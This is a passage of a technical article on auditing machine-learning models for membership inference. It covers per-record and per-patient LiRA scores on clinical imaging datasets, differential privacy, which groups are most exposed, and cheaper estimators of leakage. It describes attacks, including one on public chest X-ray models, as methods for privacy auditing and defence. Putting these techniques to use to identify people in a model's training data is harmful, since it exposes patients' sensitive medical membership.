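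A developer can't tell these cases apart by testing one model. Each record either was or wasn't in that model's training data, so the test gives only one right or wrong answer per record, which isn't enough to estimate how often the attack succeeds on that record. To measure *record-level risk*, the developer has to repeat the membership game with the same record on many trained models.

### A score for a single record

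Counting hits and false alarms for each record would take thousands of models, because an FPR of 0.1% means one false alarm in 1,000 OUT models. Knolle and colleagues manage with 200. They rely on LiRA's assumption that a record's IN and OUT values follow two normal distributions. The record's AUC then comes from the same formula as in the correction for a limited pool:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

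where m is the IN mean minus the OUT mean, and v is the sum of the two variances.

In the LiRA example, the exposed X-ray has means of 6.0 and 2.0 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5, so its AUC is Φ(4.0/1.80), or about 0.99. The typical X-ray has means of 7.0 and 6.8, and both standard deviations are 1.0, so its AUC is Φ(0.2/1.41), or about 0.56.

Each AUC is an estimate and needs a standard error. Knolle and colleagues use a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 for diagnostic tests. With n IN models, n OUT models and an AUC of A, it is

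$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{A(1-A)+(n-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}+\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-2A^2\right)}$$

With 100 models of each kind, the standard error is about 0.04 for the typical X-ray and 0.01 for the exposed one. The typical X-ray's 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.64, so it may not leak at all.

These errors matter more when the developer ranks thousands of records, because scores that are too high by chance rise to the top of the list. Even if none of 20,000 records leaked anything, the highest AUC among them would be about 0.66 with 200 models. A top score of 0.66 is therefore no evidence of a problem, but chance would almost never produce a score of 0.95.

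The hospital can calculate all this from the 128 reference models it trained for LiRA. With about 91 IN and 37 OUT models per patient, the standard error for a harmless record is 0.057, compared with 0.041 for 200 evenly split models. Researchers are also looking for record-level scores that take less compute, as in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026).

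The calculation is much easier for models that need no training on each new dataset. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, tested two of these, TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2, which take a labelled table as input and predict new rows in a single pass. They drew 4,000 random halves of a set of 1,014 maternal health records, so each record was a member 2,000 times. They corrected the standard deviations for the limited pool and reported the lower end of each record's 95% interval instead of the estimate. Even by that cautious measure, the attack's accuracy on the most exposed record was close to 100% for both models.

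An older measure, the *privacy risk score*, needs only one reference model. Song and Mittal, in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, defined it as the probability that a record is a member, given the target model's output and even odds beforehand:

$$r = \frac{\Pr(\text{output}\mid\text{member})}{\Pr(\text{output}\mid\text{member})+\Pr(\text{output}\mid\text{non-member})}$$

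They estimated both probabilities from the reference model's outputs on records with the same label. On three models of shopping data, the scores were typically within 0.05 to 0.09 of the true share of members. The scores also showed a problem that averages had hidden in a defence called adversarial regularisation, which lowered the average score but raised a few members' scores above 0.8. No member of the undefended model had reached 0.8.

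An attacker can use the privacy risk score to decide which guesses to trust, but the score doesn't distinguish between records with the same label and similar outputs. If the two X-rays in the LiRA example had the same diagnosis, the score would probably rate the typical one as riskier, as the loss attack does.

### From records to patients

Knolle and colleagues score each patient by the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient was in the data. This requires each model to train on all of a patient's records or none of them. They first sampled records individually, which underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records. An OUT model for one X-ray might have trained on another X-ray of the same patient, so it behaved much like an IN model.

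Taking the maximum inflates the scores of patients with many records. One of the datasets has about 18 mammograms per patient. If a patient's 18 images leaked nothing and their errors were independent, the highest score would still average about 0.57 with 200 models. The effect is smaller in practice because images of the same patient resemble each other.

The maximum can also be too low, because an attacker can combine records. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes an attack on ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes. The attack's AUC was 0.900 for single samples of text and 0.992 when it used all of a patient's notes. A developer can measure the risk to a patient by averaging the logit-scaled confidence over that patient's records in each model, then applying the AUC formula to those averages.

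### Seven clinical datasets

Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven datasets. The last column below shows how well the models did their medical task on new patients, so it measures usefulness and not leakage:

| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 findings | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 findings | 0.85 |
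| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | Unknown | Benign growth, malignant growth or neither | 0.87 |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | Seven categories of eye health | 0.82 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.94 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Four kinds of heart problem, or normal | 0.92 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency-department records | 201,213 | Admission to hospital | 0.82 |

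These were small networks with about 1.5 million parameters, each trained on a random half of the patients. The researchers shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time. They tuned the training for accuracy on new data and kept the version of each model that generalised best.

Online LiRA with 190 reference models did little better than guessing overall, but every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, and for some of them the attack's AUC was nearly perfect. According to Knolle and colleagues, even the model-level TPR at an FPR of 0.01% doesn't reveal these patients' exposure. Jälkö and colleagues cite a similar finding by Aerni and colleagues (2024), where the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for some records.

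TUM's description of the result, that some patients can be linked to the models with almost 100% certainty, holds only for patients whose AUC is very close to 1. The exposed X-ray in the LiRA example has an AUC of 0.99, but an attacker would detect its membership in only 26% of the models trained on it at an FPR of 0.1%, and in 70% at an FPR of 1%. For a record with an AUC of 0.95 and equal spreads, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is about 22%, which is still a serious exposure and many times what a typical patient faces.

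The scores may also be somewhat too high, because each model trained on half the available patients and the AUC formula Knolle and colleagues used doesn't correct for a limited pool. A simple correction would lower an AUC of 0.95 to 0.88, but it can overcorrect, so the right figure is probably between the two.

The whole study needs about 900 hours on one graphics processor, but the training runs are independent, so a developer can spread them over many machines. If the hospital's classifier takes ten minutes to train, 200 copies take about 33 hours on one machine. A model that takes a day to train would need 200 days of machine time, so this kind of audit is still mostly limited to small models.

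### Larger models exposed more patients

Knolle and colleagues then trained larger models on the skin photographs and counted the patients with an AUC of at least 0.95. The dataset doesn't say which photographs come from the same person, so they treated each one as a separate patient:

| Model | Image width in pixels | Patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | 64 | None |
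| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same vision transformer | 128 | 1 in 10 |

The dataset has about 16,500 photographs, so these shares amount to anywhere from one or two people to more than 1,600. The larger models were also much better at the diagnostic task, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the model that exposed the most patients.

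Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity, but other things changed too. The largest jump, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, came from giving the same type of transformer sharper images. Sharper images have more distinguishing details, which may make them easier to memorise. The transformers had also been pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs, and every model used the training settings chosen for the smallest one. The experiment shows that a developer who upgrades a model has to repeat the audit, but it doesn't show how much of the extra risk came from size.

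Exposure also grew with model size on the CheXpert X-rays, though it was lower overall. The transformers were less accurate than the residual networks on this dataset, so a hospital that chose a transformer would have had a worse model with more privacy risk.

### An attack on two published models

To show that an outsider could do this with little computing power, Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, a public software library. One was trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston. The researchers used offline RMIA and trained no models. Their only reference model came from the same library and was trained on the PadChest dataset. The attack ran without a graphics processor and reached an AUC of 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

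Those two figures are weak evidence of memorisation. The researchers used 25,000 X-rays from each hospital. For the CheXpert model, they treated Stanford's as members and Boston's as non-members, and for the other model they did the reverse. As with the new scanner in the earlier example, a model may perform better on any X-rays from its own hospital, including ones it wasn't trained on. The researchers acknowledge the difference between the hospitals' X-rays and argue that a real attacker would benefit from it too. That is a fair point if the attacker wants to know which hospital someone attended, but testing whether the models reveal individual members would require Stanford patients who weren't in the CheXpert model's training data.

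### Results under differential privacy

Knolle and colleagues also trained the electrocardiogram and mammogram models with differential privacy at several values of ε. Patient-level risk fell as ε became smaller. A differential privacy guarantee implies an upper limit on the AUC of any attack on a single record, and in most settings the attack's AUC did not exceed that limit for any patient.

Some patients remained at risk even at ε = 1, the strongest protection Knolle and colleagues tested. This is consistent with the differential privacy guarantee, which covered single records, while many patients had several. Changing k records at once can multiply ε by up to k, so for a patient with 18 mammograms, an ε of 1 per record may amount to an ε of 18. They conclude that protecting everyone fully requires a guarantee for each patient. A patient-level audit can reveal this remaining risk, which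 a record-level audit could miss.

### Which patients were most exposed

To see whom the risk falls on, Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest AUC in each of four datasets and compared its make-up with that of the whole dataset. Suppose O records from a group are in the top 1%, and the group's share of the data would predict E. The relative change is (O − E)/E. The *Pearson residual*, (O − E)/√E, shows how far the count is from what chance would produce. These were some of the largest differences they reported:

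| Dataset | Group | Change in the top 1% | Share of the group's records in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency records | Patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| Emergency records | Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| Emergency records | Patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | +126% | 2.3% |
| Mammograms | Benign finding | +60% | 1.6% |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
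| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |
| Mammograms | Finding suspicious for cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |

The last column follows from the previous column because a group with no extra risk would have 1% of its records in the top 1%. Even in the worst-affected group, 87% of records were outside the top 1%.

The mammogram models learned to predict breast density and never received the tumour findings, yet images with suspicious findings were almost 13 times as common as expected among the 1% of records most at risk. Leaving a sensitive label out of training therefore doesn't stop the people it describes from being the most exposed.

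Most of the large positive residuals were for groups that made up less than 20% of a dataset. But the correlation between group size and residual was only weak to moderate, so group size explains at most part of the pattern. The differences between racial groups in the mammogram data probably also reflect differences in breast density. The significance tests treat every record as independent, although many come from the same patient, so the p-values are likely to be too small.

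The top 1% is also a relative measure. If the highest AUC in a dataset were 0.6, some groups could still be overrepresented in the top 1%, but nobody would be at much risk. A developer should report the AUCs of the records in the top 1% as well as the groups they come from.

### What makes a record vulnerable

A record is exposed when training on it changes the model's confidence in it by much more than that confidence normally varies between models. This depends largely on whether the model can learn the same thing from other training records. In a set of X-rays, the number of similar images therefore matters more than the number of patients with the same disease. Fifty patients with a rare disease may be fairly safe if their X-rays look alike, while a patient with a common disease may be exposed if an unusual posture or an old implant makes the X-ray unlike any other.

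Wrong labels can have the same effect. Suppose an X-ray clearly shows pneumonia but is labelled "healthy". Models trained without it would give "healthy" a probability of perhaps 2%, while models trained on it might memorise the error and give 60%. On the logit scale, the probability rises from −3.9 to 0.4. If the logits in each group of models have a standard deviation of 1.5, the record's AUC is 0.98. The labels for both sets of chest X-rays were extracted by software from radiologists' reports, so some of the most exposed X-rays in the study may be mislabelled.

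Some classes are also harder to learn than others. On a model that classified Texas hospital stays into 100 categories, Song and Mittal found a correlation of 0.94 between a category's average privacy risk score and the gap between its training and test performance. When they retrained the model after removing individual records, its output on a removed record tended to change more if that record had a high score.

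A record's vulnerability also varies with the rest of the dataset, as Guépin and colleagues argue, and with the random seed, as Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues found when they repeated their LiRA experiment.

### Why accurate models may have to memorise some records

Feldman's long-tail theory offers a reason why good models expose rare records. Suppose the hospital's patients include 500 rare patterns of disease, each occurring in one patient in 20,000. In a training set of 20,000 patients, about 184 of these patterns will appear exactly once, and together they will account for about 0.9% of future patients. A model can predict correctly for these patients only by learning each pattern from its single example. Its behaviour on that pattern then depends on one person's record, and an attacker can detect that dependence.

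Training also can't distinguish the one-off examples that are worth learning from those that aren't. An unusual X-ray might show a real but rare disease, or it might have a labelling error that will never recur. A training procedure that fits the useful examples will tend to fit the useless ones too.

Knolle and colleagues see their results as support for this theory and conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, especially for rare diseases. The results on skin photographs fit the theory, since accuracy and exposure rose together. The CheXpert results fit it less well, because the transformers exposed more patients without being more accurate, so at least some of their memorisation did not improve performance.

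The tests by Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues are stronger evidence that much of the leak is avoidable. Their CIFAR-10 models that best resisted LiRA were also the most accurate, at 97.0% compared with 93.6% for the original recipe. These models combined measures against overfitting with earlier training on other pictures. The result is consistent with the theory if the earlier training had already taught the model many of the rare patterns. A hospital may not be able to do such training for a disease that no public dataset contains. Overall accuracy can also hide a loss on rare cases, so a developer who reduces memorisation should check the accuracy for rare diseases separately.

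### What the AUC can miss

The AUC summarises a record's exposure over all thresholds, so it can miss a leak that happens in few training runs but is easy to detect when it does. Suppose that in 95% of training runs a record has no effect on the model's confidence in it, but in the other 5% the model memorises it completely and its confidence is far above that of any OUT model. The true AUC is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.53, which suggests little risk. Yet at an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker detects membership in 5% of the models trained on the record. If the confidences were normally distributed, a record would need an AUC of about 0.85 to be that exposed. Jälkö and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but still consider the AUC a practical alternative, because measuring each record's TPR at a low FPR would take far more models.

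A developer can look for such leaks by counting how many IN models are more confident about a record than every OUT model. With 100 IN models, a leak that occurs 5% of the time should appear in about five. But small counts are unreliable. In each of their 12 repeats, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also listed the pictures that LiRA detected in at least one IN model with no false alarms among 128 OUT models. Only about 2% of the pictures on at least one list were on all 12. Requiring between two and five detections raised this to at most about 3%.

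The closed-form AUC also compares only average confidence. If training on a record leaves its mean confidence unchanged but halves the standard deviation from 2.0 to 1.0, the closed form gives 0.50. LiRA's likelihood ratio uses the difference in spread, and its AUC would be 0.70 by the formula that Jälkö and colleagues derive for it. In the unusual case where training lowers a model's confidence in a record, the closed form gives an AUC below 0.5. A record at 0.2 is as exposed as one at 0.8, because the attacker can reverse the guess, but a developer who sorts from highest to lowest would put it at the bottom of the list.

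### Working through the list

The hospital has scores for 28,000 patients, but 8,000 of them were non-members, whom this release can't expose as training members. It can work through the other 20,000 as follows:

1. **Rank the patients.** Correct the standard deviations for the limited pool and calculate each patient's AUC and standard error. Sort by the lower end of the 95% interval, so that a patient doesn't reach the top through a noisy estimate. Next to it, list the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from the fitted distributions, and the number of IN models that beat every OUT model.
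2. **Inspect the top 1%.** A radiologist looks at the X-rays of these 200 patients for wrong labels, names or dates printed on the image, unusual equipment and rare diseases. The hospital can correct a wrong label and crop out a printed name, but a rare disease may be exactly what the model needs to learn.
3. **Compare its make-up with the whole dataset.** If 6% of patients are children, 12 would be expected among the 200. If there are 30, the change is +150% and the Pearson residual is 5.2, far more than chance would explain. Counting patients instead of X-rays avoids treating one person's images as independent.
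4. **Retrain for the most exposed.** For the top 20 patients, train models on the real dataset with and without each one.

Protection shouldn't be limited to the top 1% of records, because the records in that group change from one repeat to the next. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues ranked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in each of their 12 repeats and listed the top 500, or 1%, each time. Two lists shared 330 pictures on average, and only 134 pictures were on all 12. About 70% of the pictures that dropped out of the top 500 were still in the top 3%, and 90% were in the top 6%. The hospital could therefore inspect 200 patients by hand but apply any protective measure to the top 1,000.

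The last step takes the most computing time. The 20 patients can share 100 models trained on the full dataset, but each also needs 100 models trained without them, which makes 2,100 models. At ten minutes each, that is 350 hours. The result can differ a lot from the first ranking. Guépin and colleagues found that, for a small network that predicts income from census records, averaging over datasets missed every record whose AUC on the real dataset was above 0.8. The first ranking may therefore miss patients who are exposed only in the real dataset, so it's worth including a few randomly chosen patients in this step.

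Deleting the exposed patients from the training data isn't a simple solution, because removing them can leave other patients more exposed.

The finished list needs at least as much protection as the training data. It shows which patients were in the training set and which of them an attacker could most easily find, and it probably includes many with rare diseases. The means and standard deviations used to make the list are equally sensitive, because anyone who has them can run LiRA on the released model without training any reference models. The reference models need protection too, because each was trained on real patients' data and may leak as much as the target model.

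The hospital should keep all these files in the same secure environment as the patient records, limit access to the people doing the audit, and delete them once it no longer needs them. A published report can give the number of patients above certain AUCs and the make-up of the top 1%, but it should merge very small groups. A table showing that the top 1% includes one patient with a particular rare disease could reveal that person's membership without any attack on the model.

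## Estimating the risk without training reference models

A developer can usually run one full LiRA audit on the model they plan to release, but a team may compare 40 configurations before choosing that model and then retrain it every week. Dodd and colleagues took a median of 20.6 hours on an A100 graphics processor to train 64 reference models for one image configuration, so attacking 40 configurations would take about 34 days. For a GPT-2 model with a billion parameters, they estimate 932 hours for 127 reference models. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, secure research environments have a similar problem because their staff may have to screen many candidate models before any can leave.

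Several methods use the losses or weights from ordinary training to predict LiRA's results with less compute. They don't attack the model, so their results are neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much it leaks. They are most useful for deciding which models and records to test with a full attack.

### Estimating a model's TPR from its losses

The loss attack is bad at identifying members but good at ruling out non-members, and Dodd and colleagues use this strength to estimate how many members LiRA would identify.

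Suppose the hospital draws its members and non-members at random from one pool, with one X-ray per patient. If the model had trained on neither group, about the same share of each would have a loss above 2.0. After training, 160 of the 8,000 non-members (2%) have a loss that high, but only 20 of the 20,000 members (0.1%) do. So training gave a low loss to about 1.9% of members that would otherwise have had a high one. LiRA gives high scores to X-rays with this pattern, a low loss on the target model and high losses on the OUT models. In the image classifiers that Dodd and colleagues studied, most of the members with the highest LiRA scores fitted it.

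The 2% is the loss attack's *true negative rate* (TNR), the share of non-members it correctly calls non-members. The 0.1% is its *false negative rate* (FNR), the share of members it wrongly calls non-members.

This count works only if training on a record makes models agree much more closely about it. LiRA's score has one term for that effect, log(σ_out/σ_in), which contributed 0.41 in the worked example. If the IN and OUT models vary equally, with standard deviation σ, this variance-ratio term is zero and only a mean-shift term remains:

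$$\Lambda \approx \frac{(\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})(2\phi-\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})}{2\sigma^2}$$

The variance-ratio term is large for image classifiers, whose non-members have a long tail of high losses that members lack, but close to zero for the GPT-2 models. Dodd and colleagues attribute the difference partly to near-duplicates in text, since a model that has seen similar passages learns little from one more. Member and non-member losses then have nearly the same symmetric distribution, so there is no tail to count. The loss attack's AUC works better here because it compares every member with every non-member. They calculate that the AUC measures the shift with about a third of the TNR's noise in an example with 10,000 records in each group and a shift of half a standard deviation.

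The whole estimate has four steps:

1. Run the trained model on its training and test sets, and save every loss.
2. Take a normal distribution with the mean of the test losses and the standard deviation of the training losses. Compare its cumulative curve with that of the actual test losses, and let s be the largest vertical gap between them. A large s means that the test losses have a different shape, usually a heavy tail.
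3. If s is above 0.5, calculate the loss attack's TNR, with the FNR set to the FPR of interest. Otherwise, calculate its AUC.
4. Convert the result into a LiRA TPR, using a line fitted to models that have already been through a full attack.

For image classifiers, the line starts at zero, and its slope depends on the attack's strength. Dodd and colleagues ran LiRA with 8 to 64 reference models and extrapolated from those results to estimate slopes of 0.75 for 128 models and 0.88 for 256. At the hospital's TNR of 2%, the predicted TPR would therefore be about 1.5% for an attack with 128 reference models.

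### How accurate the estimate is

Dodd and colleagues tested the method on 37 combinations of ten image architectures and four datasets. They fitted a line for each of several predictors and measured the typical (root-mean-square) error in LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%:

| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Loss attack's TNR | 0.036 |
| RMIA with two reference models | 0.046 |
| Loss attack's AUC | 0.068 |
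| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.086 |

On five GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the AUC predicted LiRA's TPR with an error of 0.018. This error is smaller, but the line was fitted to only five models.

An error of 0.036 is 3.6 percentage points, more than twice the TPR of 1.5% predicted for the hospital. The estimate can distinguish a model that leaks 20% of its members from one that leaks 2%, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 2% from 5%. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to skip the full attack.

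Ranking models is easier than predicting their exact TPRs. Within each image dataset, ranking the architectures by TNR gave nearly the same order as LiRA, with a Spearman correlation between 0.92 and 0.95 (1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). But these rankings compared nine or ten quite different architectures. They may be less reliable for a team choosing between learning rates for one architecture, because those models probably differ much less.

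*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* shows how hard it can be to rank similar models. Its experiments used 44 simple networks on each of two datasets, with different sizes, learning rates and weight decay. The accuracy gap had a Spearman correlation with LiRA's AUC of 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on a tabular dataset. Its correlations with the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% were 0.04 and −0.34, so for ranking models by TPR it was useless on CIFAR-10 and misleading on the tabular dataset. The paper proposes statistics calculated from the weights alone, which need no data. Combining the best of these with the accuracy gap explained 82% and 62% of the variation in AUC, but only 19% and 16% of the variation in the logarithm of the TPR. A measure that takes little compute can therefore predict AUC well and still miss leakage at low FPRs. These results don't contradict Dodd and colleagues,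 because the experiments didn't include the loss attack's TNR.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues suggest another simple measure, the ratio of test loss to training loss, which was strongly related to LiRA's success in their experiments. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* cites earlier work on decision trees that used measures of a model's structure. The models these measures flagged were usually vulnerable, but the measures missed many other vulnerable models, so a developer can use such a measure to reject a model early but not to approve one.

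### Where the estimate breaks down

A line fitted in one project may not fit another. When Dodd and colleagues left out one architecture at a time and predicted its results from the others, the error hardly changed, at 0.038. When they left out a whole dataset, it rose to 0.064, largely because CIFAR-100 models leak more than the rest and the line had to be extrapolated. A line fitted to image models had an error of 0.098 on text and tabular tasks. It mostly overestimated the leak, which is safer than underestimating it, but Dodd and colleagues still recommend fitting a new slope for each type of task.

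The rule for choosing between the TNR and the AUC is also not clear-cut. The GPT-2 models had s below 0.07 and the image classifiers had s between 0.35 and 0.89, so the recommended cutoff of 0.5 would pick the AUC for some image classifiers. To test harder cases, Dodd and colleagues added 41 models trained with RelaxLoss, a defence that makes member and non-member losses more alike. Over all 83 models, the best cutoff gave an error of 0.060, compared with 0.074 for always using the TNR and 0.078 for always using the AUC. When s is between about 0.1 and 0.6, it makes sense to calculate both and see which better predicts the results of a few full attacks.

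The RelaxLoss results also suggest that training a model to lower the estimate makes the estimate less reliable. As the defence made the two sets of losses more similar, the TNR became a worse predictor of LiRA's success. Any team that picks the model with the lowest of 40 estimates faces a milder version of this problem, because the method has probably underestimated that model's leak.

This method depends on the test set as much as an attack does. If the hospital's test X-rays came from a new scanner, more of them would have high losses, and the TNR would rise even if the model leaked nothing. The method also gives one figure for the whole model, so it can't reveal the few patients that an attacker could identify almost every time.

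### Ranking records by their losses during training

A record's losses earlier in training can show whether the record was easy or the model memorised it, which the final loss alone doesn't show. An easy record usually reaches a low loss within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while an unusual record's loss may stay high for much longer and then drop when the model memorises it. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an oddly coloured frog in CIFAR-10, whose loss stayed fairly high until about epoch 70 of 100.

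They save each record's loss once per epoch and score the record by the *interquartile range* of those losses, which is the 75th percentile minus the 25th. Suppose a typical X-ray has a loss below 0.1 from epoch 10 onwards. Both percentiles are below 0.1, so its score is too. If an unusual X-ray stays near 2.0 for 60 epochs and then falls to 0.05, its score is about 1.95.

The score can miss a vulnerable example if its loss stays high for most of training. If the loss stayed near 2.0 for 80 epochs before falling, both percentiles would be near 2.0 and the score would be close to zero. The average loss over all epochs would still be high, and in the tests by Pollock and colleagues it worked about as well as the interquartile range. A developer who has saved the losses can calculate both measures.

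To test the score, Pollock and colleagues ran LiRA with 256 reference models against a CIFAR-10 classifier. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA detected 2,435 of the 25,000 members. They then checked how many of the highest-scoring pictures were among those 2,435:

| Share of pictures selected | Selected pictures that LiRA detected | LiRA's detections that were selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 9% |
| 5% | 76% | 39% |
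| 10% | 60% | 61% |
| 20% | 42% | 86% |

Choosing 1% of pictures by final loss gave only 21% in the middle column, whereas choosing at random would give about 10%. The interquartile range did slightly better on CIFAR-100 (97%) and worse with a smaller network on CIFAR-10 (79%). So the top of the list is reliable, but a short list misses most of the pictures that LiRA can detect. Over all members, the score's Spearman correlation with LiRA's ranking was between 0.50 and 0.75, depending on the dataset and model.

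LiRA's detections also depend on the training run. When Pollock and colleagues retrained the target with up to ten random seeds, 96% of the pictures in the top 1% were detected by LiRA in at least half of the runs, and 77% were detected in every run.

Saving the losses that training calculates anyway added no measurable time. If the model trains on altered copies of each picture, the developer needs an extra pass over the originals, which made each epoch about 20% slower. The developer has to plan for this before training, or at least save a copy of the model after each epoch.

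The scores have no natural cutoff, so they don't show whether the highest-scoring records are at risk. The interquartile range was also less accurate on models that leaked less. When Pollock and colleagues clipped each record's gradient to limit its influence on training, the share of correct selections among the top 5% of pictures fell to 37% at a false positive rate of 1%, even with the looser of two clipping limits.

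### Ranking records with one finished model

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* describes a method that needs only the finished model and its training data. The method combines how unusual a record's features are with how badly the model fits that record.

The idea comes from linear regression. Let X be the table of training features and x_i the features of record i. The record's *leverage* measures how much it pulls the fitted line towards itself:

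$$h_i = x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$$

Leverage is between 0 and 1, and records with unusual combinations of features have more of it. If the model's error on the record is e_i, its error after retraining without that record would be exactly e_i/(1 − h_i). The squared error would therefore rise by

$$\Delta_i = \frac{e_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2} - e_i^2$$

Suppose two patients both have an error of 0.5, but one has a leverage of 0.01 and the other 0.2. Removing the first patient from the training data would raise the model's squared error on that patient by 0.005. Removing the second would raise the squared error on the second patient by 0.14, about 28 times as much. The loss attack would treat the two patients identically because their errors are equal.

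Neural networks have no such exact formula, so the method uses an approximation and applies it only to the last layer, treating the previous layer's outputs as the features. For linear regression, the approximation is

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{2e_i^2h_i}{1-h_i}$$

The approximation gives 0.125 for the second patient, close to the true 0.14. It is much less accurate when the model has almost memorised a record. With a leverage of 0.9 and an error of 0.05, the true increase is 0.25, but the approximation gives 0.045.

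In the experiments, researchers measured LiRA's success on each record with 200 reference models and listed the most vulnerable 1%. They then counted how many of those records were in the top 5% by the new score, where random selection would find 5% of them. These are some of the results:

| Data and model | New score | Loss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-cell images, last layer trained on a fixed vision model | 90.4% | 74.3% |
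| California house prices, small network | 74.9% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62.8% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 36.8% | 23.5% |
| Film reviews, small BERT model | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 18.3% | 22.1% |
| Film reviews, last layer trained on a fixed BERT model | 8.2% | 10.7% |

The fixed BERT model had learned little during training, which may explain the result in the last row. On ImageNet-100, some models fitted their training data almost perfectly, and leverage ranked records nearly the same way as loss. The paper also used a rougher calculation for this dataset because the last layer was large. Over whole datasets, the score's Spearman correlation with LiRA's ranking ranged from 0.04 to 0.81, and on CIFAR-10 it was no higher than the loss's correlation. The score adds information beyond the loss mostly for the highest-ranked records.

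These percentages aren't comparable with those of Pollock and colleagues, who counted any picture that LiRA detected on one model, which was about a tenth of the training set. Finding the most vulnerable 1% over many models is harder. For the CIFAR-10 network, only 26% of the new score's top 1% were also in LiRA's top 1%.

The calculation took about a minute for the CIFAR-100 model, compared with 44 hours to train the 200 reference models. A version that used the whole network took over two hours for a CIFAR-10 model and found fewer of the vulnerable records. With a small change to the formula, the score also works on records outside the training set, so a hospital could check new patients' records before adding them.

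Both record-level methods may underestimate the risk to patients with several similar X-rays. Removing one of a patient's 18 mammograms changes little if the other 17 stay in the training data, so each has low leverage. The model may also learn all 18 early because they reinforce one another, which would keep their loss ranges small. Knolle and colleagues had the same problem when they sampled records instead of patients. For such data, the hospital still needs an audit that adds and removes whole patients.

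### When to use estimates and when to run the attack

The hospital could combine the cheap estimates with a few full attacks as follows:

1. While comparing configurations, save each record's loss after every epoch and estimate the TPR of each finished model. Drop configurations that are less accurate than another and also appear to leak more.
2. Run LiRA with 64 reference models on four configurations whose estimates range from the lowest to the highest. Fit the line to these results. If LiRA puts the four in a different order, don't rely on the estimates to choose between configurations. An uninformative estimate would get the order right only once in 24 times.
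3. Run the full patient-level audit on the release candidate, however low its estimate. Include patients with high scores on the cheap rankings among those tested by retraining with and without them.
4. After each weekly retraining, estimate the TPR again. The reference models from the full audit have the same recipe, so the spread of their estimates shows how much the figure varies by chance. Run LiRA if the new estimate falls outside that spread, and every three months in any case.
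5. If the architecture, data source, augmentation or task changes, or the team adds a defence, check the line against at least two new full attacks before using it again.

The saved losses and record scores need the same protection as the audit results.

The table compares this schedule with running LiRA every time. It is based on ten minutes to train one model, plus three minutes per model to save the losses and calculate the estimate. It leaves out the models the hospital would train anyway and retraining for individual patients.

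| Stage | LiRA every time | Estimates and selected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 40 configurations | 2,560 reference models, 427 hours | 256 reference models and 40 estimates, 45 hours |
| Audit the release candidate | 128 reference models, 21 hours | 128 reference models, 21 hours |
| Retrain weekly for a year | 3,328 reference models, 555 hours | 256 reference models and 52 estimates, 45 hours |
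| Total | 1,003 hours | 111 hours |

The middle column is somewhat pessimistic because similar configurations can share reference models, as long as they use the same data augmentation.

If training took a day instead of ten minutes, the 640 reference models in the right-hand column would need 640 days of machine time. The hospital could instead run RMIA with four reference models in each of the nine attacks, which would take 36 days, and save a larger LiRA audit for the release candidate if it had enough machine time.

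## Testing large language models

Training even four reference models is impractical for a developer whose own model took months to train. The tests described so far also rely on the assumptions that training goes over each record many times and that the developer can cleanly separate members from non-members, which do not hold for large language models.

A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a passage of T tokens is the average negative log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

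$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a model is often trained on its data only about once. One web page among billions changes the model very little, which leaves less for an attack to detect.

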